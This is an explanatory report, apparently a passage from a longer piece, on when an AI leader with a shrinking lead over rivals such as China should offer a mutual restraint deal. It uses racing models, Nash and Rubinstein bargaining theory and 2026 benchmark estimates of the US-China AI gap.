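# When an AI leader with a shrinking lead should offer its rivals a restraint deal

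## What a restraint deal is and why a lead gives leverage

A restraint deal is an agreement in which the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and their rivals all limit or pause dangerous development, meaning work that could lead to a catastrophe such as humans losing control of an AI system. The leader is the company or country with the most capable AI, and a laggard is any rival that could catch up. The lead is the number of months since the leader reached the laggard's current capability. A leader can usually ask for better terms than a laggard can, but its bargaining position weakens as the lead shrinks, so a leader that wants a deal has to decide when to propose one.

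Companies and countries can both fill these roles. In July 2026, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for government help to build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison made in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whatever the others do, each company does better by pressing on, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company can slow only its own pace, so one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. It extends this argument to countries.

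Most proposals for deals between countries concern the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has drafted a deal called Plan A. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause in 2035 when their systems match top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited facilities.

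In a restraint deal, the laggard gives up its chance to catch up for as long as the terms last, and the leader gives up its chance to pull further ahead. Some proposals would also end the leader's lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would cede the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information during verification and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The paper still favors the treaty because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous. In Gan's model, both countries stop capability research, continue safety research and keep the gap between them fixed. The two sides therefore also have to bargain over whether the leader keeps its lead.

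### Why racing makes development less safe

The case for a restraint deal rests on the claim that developers in a close race take fewer precautions than they would alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this claim into a simple model that later writers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

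Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The laggard therefore has no reason to sprint as long as s ≤ Δ/e, and the leader sets its safety at that limit. With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one in two. If the lead halves, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to three in four. The leader wins in both cases, but it gives up more safety to do so when its lead is smaller.

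These figures depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states by letting luck play a part and varying how decisive a small advantage is. In its model, races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more decisive, because cutting precautions then raises the chance of winning by more. When progress depends mostly on luck, cutting precautions helps little, so states keep them. States that know each other's capabilities compete less when they are far apart but reduce safety drastically when they are close.

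Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of close rivals. The United States treated its satellite programme as a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and put its own first satellite into orbit four months later. Cases like this illustrate the mechanism but do not test it.

A wide gap is not always safer, either. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, according to a 2021 paper by Stafford and co-authors, as cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A bitter rival that is far behind may have little to lose by taking the risk.

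If racing endangers everyone, the leader could in principle just slow down. Gan's model shows the difficulty. He gives each country a payoff for every combination of choices, in units that he picked for illustration:

| | Laggard holds back | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, laggard 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, laggard 0.6 | 1.0 each |

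Each side gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether the other side holds back (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). So both advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they both held back. In a breakout, one party advances while the other keeps to the deal, and the party that advances gets 3.2. A restraint deal has to remove the temptation to try this.

Not every race has this structure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states think losing control would be bad enough, each prefers to pause if the other does, and the main obstacle is lack of trust. When they think it would be less bad, and especially when the two are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. The gains from a deal therefore depend partly on how bad the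 two governments believe the worst case to be, and they may not agree.

### How a bargain divides the gain

Two sides that both prefer a deal to a race still have to settle its terms. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a bargaining situation as one in which the players share an interest in cooperating but disagree over how. A party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away, which here usually means racing. The gain from a deal is the parties' combined payoff with the deal minus their combined payoff without it. In Gan's table, each side gains 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from avoided development costs. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of the gain.

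The standard account of how two parties divide a gain comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash measured each party's improvement over its fallback, the outcome it would get without cooperation, and set conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. The parties should not settle for one bargain when another would be better for both. Parties in identical positions should get identical results. If the two would agree on a certain bargain from a long list of possibilities, they should agree on the same one from a shorter list that still contains it. Only the bargain that makes the product of the two improvements as large as possible satisfies all of these conditions. If the parties can also pay each other in something that both value in proportion to its amount, such as money, the product is largest when the improvements are equal, so each party gets its fallback plus half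 of the gain.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 points to the leader and laggard together. If they race instead, the leader can expect 40 and the laggard 20, so the deal adds 100 − 60 = 40 points. Each side takes half of that, leaving the leader with 60 and the laggard with 40. This split maximizes the product of their gains, which is 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 25 × 15 = 375 for a split of 65 to 35. Now suppose the laggard has caught up and each side can expect 30 from racing. The deal still adds 40 points, but the split is 50 to 50. The leader got 20 points more than the laggard in the first deal because it could expect 20 more from racing.

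So in Nash's solution the leader does better without getting more than half of the gain. Muthoo explains that the party that is less impatient for an agreement, or less averse to the risk that talks break down, tends to get the larger part of the gain. This matters for a leader whose lead is shrinking, because delay hurts it in a way that it does not hurt the laggard. Its impatience may weaken its bargaining position even while it still has the better fallback.

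Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, but rival governments don't meet these conditions. They also have no obvious way to compensate each other for restraint, although a share in the benefits of AI might serve. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory, with profits and governance split equally between the two countries.

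Economists also disagree about which fallback counts. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised economists for putting outside options straight into Nash's formula. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. In the first example above, two equally patient parties would therefore split the 100 points evenly. The leader's threat to leave with 40 would not be credible when 50 was on offer, and only a racing payoff above 50 would improve its terms.

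Muthoo accepts this principle and distinguishes the outside option from the inside option, which is what a party receives while the talks go on. If neither side has an attractive outside option, the inside options determine the split. AI developers keep developing during negotiations, so the leader benefits from its lead in every month without an agreement. That makes Nash's formula a reasonable first approximation here, but a leader should not count on every point of its racing payoff being reflected in the terms.

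### Where the leader's advantage comes from and why it passes

A lead improves the leader's fallback if there is no deal, because it raises the leader's odds of winning a race. Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at mile zero, may reasonably run. If both are on the starting line, they should call the race off.

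Gan's payoff formula illustrates the same point. A country's expected payoff from racing is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the sum of the value of survival and the value of the country's expected share of strategic control, minus the cost of development. His baseline has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, survival worth 1, full control worth 4 and a development cost of 0.8. If each side expects half of the control, racing is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 to each. If the leader instead expects three quarters, racing is worth 1.6 to the leader and 0.4 to the laggard.

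People on the leading side also say that a lead gives leverage. Lawder, of Reuters, reported in May 2026 that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had called it essential to keep the American lead in AI and had said that this lead is why Beijing is interested in discussing guardrails. Anthropic, in a policy paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Both Bessent and Anthropic have a stake in this conclusion. Bessent was also describing the other side's motives, and Beijing may have its own reasons to want guardrails.

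The leader's advantage is temporary because a laggard does not have to discover everything itself. In Gan's model, the laggard advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the catch-up time, the time the laggard would need to draw level if the leader stopped today, can be longer than the lead. In Gan's illustration, a laggard six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. A leader can therefore pause alone for a limited time without being caught, but each month of the pause uses up some of the advantage that would have helped it negotiate good terms.

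The racing model also gives a rough measure of the loss. For the case where the better performer always wins and both sides know their relative capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues derive a payoff of Δ/e for the leader and (1 − e)Δ/e for the laggard, as long as Δ is smaller than e. The difference is Δ, the gap in capability. If a deal splits the gain equally, the leader still does better than the laggard by Δ, so halving the lead halves that advantage, and at parity it disappears. Both racing payoffs also fall as the gap closes, because the race becomes more dangerous. In this model, a shrinking lead therefore makes a deal more valuable to the two sides together but weakens the leader's claim to the larger share.

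### Offer now, offer later or never offer

A leader whose lead is shrinking can offer a deal now, while its fallback without one is strongest. But the laggard can see this trend too. If it expects to catch up in a year, it may refuse terms that reflect today's gap and wait for equal ones.

The leader can offer a deal later. By then the laggard has less to gain from waiting, and both sides may understand the danger better. But the terms will probably be closer to equal, and both sides will spend the months in between racing, with whatever risk that carries.

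A leader can also make no offer and rely on finishing first. Goldstein and Salib, who argue for cooperation at parity, accept that racing can be rational for a side that is far ahead. They also describe races with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before, for example because better AI speeds up work on the next generation. A leader that believes it is in such a race is the least willing to offer a deal, although it has the most to give its rivals. It may want a deal only once its lead is too small to get good terms.

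The choice among the three depends first on how quickly the lead is shrinking. A leader with several years left can try again if its rivals refuse the first offer, while one with a few months may get only one attempt.

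## Estimating the lead and how fast it is shrinking

A leader choosing when to offer a deal needs to know how large its lead is and how long the lead will last. Published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 range from about two months to nine months. Much of the spread arises because some people compare test scores, some compare computing power, and others estimate how long China would take to catch up.

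### Months behind on tests

Analysts usually estimate a lead by taking the laggard's best model and finding when the leader first had one as good. Most published estimates are for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so analysts often treat the open-weight lag as the Chinese lag. These categories only roughly match, because OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba, a Chinese company, keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

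Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. Its earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

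In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Among American models, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, in August 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, in November. The margins of error on all three scores are wider than the differences between them.

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models.

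The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large effect of this sort when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model matched American models about two months old. On benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them non-public, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

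CAISI borrows its method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimates both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. This puts every model on one scale, so CAISI can compare the American and Chinese trends. The measured gap still depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a public mathematics benchmark, but 44% to the OpenAI model's 78% on PortBench, a non-public test of software engineering.

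Two months later, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

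The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar figures for cyber skills. In its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its count the lead had shrunk. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also warns against applying the figures to other skills, or assuming that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

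Results from Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, suggested that those jumps were hard to repeat quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models gained it in 20 cases on average. The assessment used only a few benchmarks and did not convert the gap into months.

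By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. A month earlier, Epoch found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
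| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

A reasonable estimate from these results is a lead of about six months, with an error of at least two months either way. This estimate covers only models that outsiders can test. A company knows how far its unreleased models are ahead of its public ones, but its government may not, and its rivals can only guess.

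### The lead in computing power

The American lead looks much larger when measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, about eleven times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on Epoch's index. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 despite using an estimated 86 times as much computing power. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even large errors would leave a wide gap in computing power.

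The compute used in one training run is therefore a poor guide to how good a model is. It also leaves out the compute used for the experiments behind the run and for serving customers. Total compute matters more for what a laggard could do on its own once it has little left to copy, and so for how long it would take to catch up.

### From the lead to the catch-up time

Gan's formula for the catch-up time assumes that the leader stops with a capability lead of G₀. The laggard's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability each month, and copying from the leader closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap.

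1. With the leader halted, a gap of size G shrinks by a + δG per month.
2. After t months the gap is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. It reaches zero at T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), which is the catch-up time. Here u = δG₀/a, the speed of copying divided by the speed of the laggard's own research at the moment the leader stops.
3. If the laggard was keeping pace before the halt, the lead in months is the gap divided by the laggard's total speed, G₀/(a + δG₀).
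4. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

The last expression contains only u, so the lead and the catch-up time are enough to work out how much of the laggard's progress comes from copying. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Copying then supplies 3.9 of every 4.9 units of progress, or about 80%.

In this example, each month copying closes about 13% of the remaining gap, and the laggard's own research closes about 3.4% of the original gap. Six months after the leader stops, the laggard has closed 69% of the gap. Closing the remaining 31% takes another six months.

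The twelve months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which also suggested a lead of four to eight months. Nobody measured it. Gan therefore does not show that 80% of the laggard's progress is copied. He shows that it must be if both figures are right and the model is a fair description. The result changes a good deal with the lead:

| Lead | Catch-up time | u | Share copied |
|---|---|---|---|
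| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

The copied share changes just as much with the catch-up time. If a laggard six months behind needed only eight months to catch up, the same formula would give a copied share of about 45%. The formula also assumes constant research speeds. In Gan's fuller model, where research accelerates, the copied share starts at 81%.

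A leader may prefer to slow down rather than stop. In the constant-speed model, the laggard never overtakes the leader if the leader moves at least as fast as the laggard's own research. In the six-and-twelve-month example, this minimum is about a fifth of the leader's original speed. But the gap still narrows at that pace, and the catch-up time falls with it.

### What shrinks a lead

A laggard can copy by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, or using distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. The committee is arguing for penalties for illicit extraction, and its finding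 does not specify what share of the progress comes from copying.

In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported, yet it did poorly on the hardest cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation would explain these uneven results if it mainly passes on skills that users can get from a public model, since American companies put safeguards on the cyber skills of their public models. But if Kimi K3's developer had put more effort into coding, the results would look the same.

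NDTV reports that some observers draw the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3, seeing it as a sign that Chinese companies no longer simply copy American systems. If they are right, the leader has less time than the 80% figure implies, because a laggard that relies on its own research does not slow down much as it catches up.

Theft could shrink a lead faster than any of this. Stolen research methods would speed up copying in Gan's model, but stolen weights would close the gap to the stolen model at once, and the formula would no longer apply. Benchmark scores would not show the theft until the thief released or used a model, and even then they would not show whether the gain came from theft, distillation or good research.

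Buying chips works more slowly, by speeding up the laggard's own research. Gan compares laggards that are all six months behind and start at the same speed, but rely on copying to different degrees. A laggard that gets 81% of its progress from copying needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. One that gets 41% from copying needs 7.6 months, and one that does not copy at all needs six. If that last laggard also has as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months.

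### What could widen a lead

Restrictions on chips and on copying could widen the lead again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, and attributed the risk to export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Even if this forecast proves right, it would be hard to tell which of these pressures had widened the lead, because they are all acting at once.

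Gan estimates their effects separately. Halving the growth of the laggard's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the rate of copying raises it to 14.9. On these numbers, guarding secrets helps more than restricting chips, but neither delays the laggard by more than about three months.

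That ranking depends on the judgement that the catch-up time is twelve months. In Gan's constant-speed formula, a small cut in the laggard's own research adds time in proportion to the lead, while a small cut in copying adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lead. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, cutting either by 10% adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is eight months, the cut in own research still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in copying adds only 0.2. A leader that wants to widen its lead should first find out how much its rival copies.

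AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap in capability much more. Gan's model runs from when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to reach the end, and about 15 of those months to get halfway. A laggard following the same path six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished, so the gap in capability would be far larger than at the start, though the lead would still be six months.

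It is unclear whether automating AI research has begun to favour the leader. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their own models already speed up their research. If the companies' claims are all true, automation need not widen the lead.

### How a leader could misread its own trend

Comparing results from different tests at different dates can suggest a false trend. UK AISI estimated a cyber lead of four to seven months in July, and Epoch estimated six to seven months in October, but they used different tasks and methods, so the difference doesn't establish that the lead grew. Organisations that track the same models can also disagree about the trend. The Decoder noted in its article on DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the index from the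 benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one.

Comparing estimates from the same organisation is safer, but these do not agree either. UK AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber skills fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four. Epoch's increase is small, and its earlier figure is an average over nearly three years. A leader could fairly conclude that its lead on cyber skills shrank up to mid-2026, but not that its overall lead did.

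Tuning to public tests makes a lead look smaller, but it may not hide the trend. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though both show essentially the same trend. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting may lower those models' scores.

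A lead can look small in test scores and still be several months long. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3%, the smallest gap on record. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but even an accurate figure could mislead, because scores converge as both sides approach the top of a test, whether or not the laggard is catching up. In CAISI's mathematics results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was only three points behind, but it was about eight months behind overall.

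A lag measured in months can be just as misleading on its own. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching an American model from only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Epoch found an average lag of four months, but the average gap over the same period was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

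The estimate also depends on the date of measurement, because the lag drops when a laggard releases a strong model, then grows by a month every month until its next release. UK AISI and yaroslavvb both count back from the release date, so they measure the lag at its lowest. Epoch avoids this problem by averaging over every day in its period. A leader that checks its lead only when a rival's launch makes the news will keep underestimating how large it usually is.

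Alarm at such moments can lead people to forecast that the gap will close. After UK AISI published its results, the chief technology officer of a company that tests AI told NDTV that the gap had fallen from ten months to four and would soon vanish. He was comparing the top of AISI's range for 2025 with the bottom of its range for 2026. The middle of the range fell from eight months to five and a half, and AISI said it was uncertain whether the gap would change in future.

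A leader can also be too calm, because the time a rival needs to catch up can fall while the lead stays the same. During a joint pause in Gan's model, the laggard's stock of chips keeps growing, so the time it would need to overtake the halted leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Benchmarks would not show this change, so the leader has to track the laggard's chips and how much of the laggard's progress is its own, as well as its models' scores.

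## Working out what a deal is worth now and later

A leader that knows how fast its lead is shrinking can estimate what a deal would bring it on each possible date. Nash's bargaining solution is only a starting point, because it leaves out the offers and refusals that lead to a deal and treats each side's fallback as fixed. The leader also needs to know which of its threats a laggard would believe, and what happens to the terms when both sides can see their fallbacks changing.

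### Bargaining by alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a model in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) compares the procedure to haggling in a street market. One player makes an offer. The other either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses it and makes a counter-offer after a delay. Past offers do not bind anyone, and the two can keep refusing forever, in which case both get nothing. Both players lose from delay because each would rather have the same share sooner.

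Suppose a leader and a laggard are dividing 100 points, and each round of delay cuts what each eventually gets by 10%.

1. Let x be the amount the leader keeps when it makes the offer, and y the amount the laggard keeps when the laggard makes the offer.
2. A laggard that refuses can make the next offer and keep y, which is worth only 0.9y to it now. The leader therefore offers exactly that much, so 100 − x = 0.9y.
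3. The same reasoning applies when the laggard makes the offer, so 100 − y = 0.9x.
4. The two equations give x = y = 52.6. The leader, going first, keeps 52.6 and the laggard accepts 47.4 at once.

Rubinstein proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the players' impatience, this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan is its best option at every stage of the talks, including stages the talks never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. If a player declares an offer final, the opponent can ignore this unless the player would do better by walking away after a refusal.

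Going first helps little when the players can answer each other quickly. If both lose 1% of the deal's value per round of delay instead of 10%, the leader keeps 50.25 of the 100 points. Differences in patience matter much more. If the leader loses 10% per round and the laggard only 5%, the leader keeps 34.5 points even though it goes first. With very short rounds, the players' shares depend only on how fast each loses value, so a leader that loses value twice as fast as the laggard gets a third of the sum.

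The form of the cost also matters. Rubinstein solved another version in which each round costs each player a fixed number of points. When the leader goes first, it takes all 100 points if its cost is lower than the laggard's, but only as much as one round costs the laggard if its cost is higher. With equal costs many outcomes are possible, and in some of them the players refuse several offers before they agree. It is unclear which version better describes rival governments.

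Players may settle because they are impatient, or because an outside event such as a military crisis could end the talks. Binmore and his co-authors report that if players do not mind delay but each refusal carries a small chance of ending the talks, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as that chance shrinks. Each player's fallback is then what it would get if the talks collapsed. When players are also impatient, but the risk of collapse matters much more than impatience, their bargaining power is about equal even if one is less patient. A leader's impatience therefore hurts it most when the talks are unlikely to collapse, because the laggard can then drag them out.

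### When a threat to walk away changes the terms

A leader can also choose to break off the talks and race. In alternating-offers bargaining, this threat changes the terms only if the leader would carry it out. Economists call this the outside option principle.

Suppose the leader has just refused an offer, and racing would bring it 40 points. It can race and get 40, or it can make the next offer and keep 52.6 a round later, which is worth 47.4 to it now. It will keep bargaining, and the laggard knows this, so the leader gets the same terms as if it could not race at all. If racing would bring 64 points, the leader would race rather than keep bargaining, so the laggard has to offer it 64, but no more. With short rounds, the leader ends up with about 64 and the laggard with about 36.

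For 100 points and a laggard with no outside option of its own, this principle and the conventional method, which uses the racing payoff as the fallback in Nash's formula, give these leader/laggard splits:

| Leader's outside option | Conventional method | Outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 40 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| 64 | 82/18 | 64/36 |

The principle did well in the outside option experiment by Binmore and colleagues, but a later experiment was less favourable to the theory. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied four things in combination: how fast the sum lost value, whether a player had an outside option, how likely the game was to end early, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and players often wasted part of the sum. Players without an outside option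 demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, the theory predicted the direction of effects better than the exact split, and players' behaviour tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted a larger difference.

Stronger parties may also fail to use their full bargaining power. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, had people earn their fallback payoffs instead of assigning them. In about a quarter of cases, one bargainer's fallback was worth more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. The subjects responded to their bargaining position less than the theory predicts. A leader with a strong fallback should therefore expect pressure towards equal shares, even when they would leave it worse off than no deal.

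The theory is also less settled than the principle suggests. In the version above, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a player can leave after the opponent has refused, and so can present an offer as final. In some equilibria of this variant the opponent believes the threat, and in others it does not. The variant may fit an AI leader better, since the leader can make a final offer and speed up its own research as soon as a laggard says no.

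Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers, one of whom values the good more. The principle predicts a single price, the greater of half the higher buyer's value and the lower buyer's full value. The players reach that price if their strategies ignore the history of the talks. If strategies can depend on that history, the price can be anything from half the higher value to all of it, and wasteful delay is possible. A leader with two rivals is in a similar position, since it can threaten to settle with one instead of the other. It may do better than the principle predicts, but it cannot count on doing so.

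### Bargaining while conditions change

In Rubinstein's model, delay makes a deal worth less, but the players otherwise face the same problem in every round. The problem changes for racing states, because the leader's chance of winning falls as its lead shrinks. In 1985, Binmore worked out how to handle cases where the sum being divided shrinks, meaning that for every deal available later there is an earlier one that both players prefer. He limited the talks to a fixed number of rounds, solved the last round first, and worked backwards. As the number of rounds grows, the set of possible outcomes narrows. If the unlimited talks have only one outcome, the answers from the limited talks approach it.

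*Bargaining in a non-stationary environment* (Coles and Muthoo, 2003) treats the problem more generally. Two players take turns making offers at fixed intervals, and the pairs of payoffs they could agree on change smoothly over time. There are generally several equilibria, but only one remains as the interval between offers shrinks towards zero. Coles and Muthoo examine when that equilibrium matches Nash's solution.

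An earlier paper, *Dynamic Bargaining Theory* (Coles, 1994), focuses on equilibria in which the players agree as soon as they start talking, but on terms that depend on when they start. This is the leader's problem in its simplest form. The paper also compares these terms with a "myopic" Nash solution. In a race, a myopic leader would put today's racing payoffs into Nash's formula and ignore what both sides expect to happen next. The example below shows how far this can mislead the leader.

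### An example solved from the last date backwards

Suppose a leader and a laggard can make a deal today, at month 6 or at month 12, and that the shares they agree to are binding. The numbers in this example are invented. A safe outcome is worth 100 points today, 90 at month 6 and 81 at month 12. It loses 10% each half-year because the two sides keep racing, which brings some danger and postpones the benefits of a deal. If they race to the end, the leader's chance of winning is 80% from today, 65% from month 6 and 50% from month 12. The winner takes whatever value the race leaves, and the loser gets nothing.

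If the talks fail on a given date, the leader either races to the end or waits for the next date, whichever is worth more to it. At month 12 it can only race. A deal gives each side what it would get if the talks failed, plus half of the total gain from agreeing. This split follows Nash's formula, which suits talks with one chance to agree on each date. The leader's payoff from racing enters the formula only on dates when it would race if the talks failed.

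First, suppose that a race destroys 20% of the value.

1. **Month 12.** A race leaves 80% of 81, which is 64.8. Each side has an even chance of winning it, so racing is worth 32.4 to each. A deal adds 81 − 64.8 = 16.2, or 8.1 each, and the split is 40.5/40.5.
2. **Month 6.** A race leaves 72, of which the leader can expect 65%, or 46.8, and the laggard 25.2. Waiting would bring the leader 40.5, so it would race. A deal adds 90 − 72 = 18, or 9 each. The leader gets 55.8 and the laggard 34.2.
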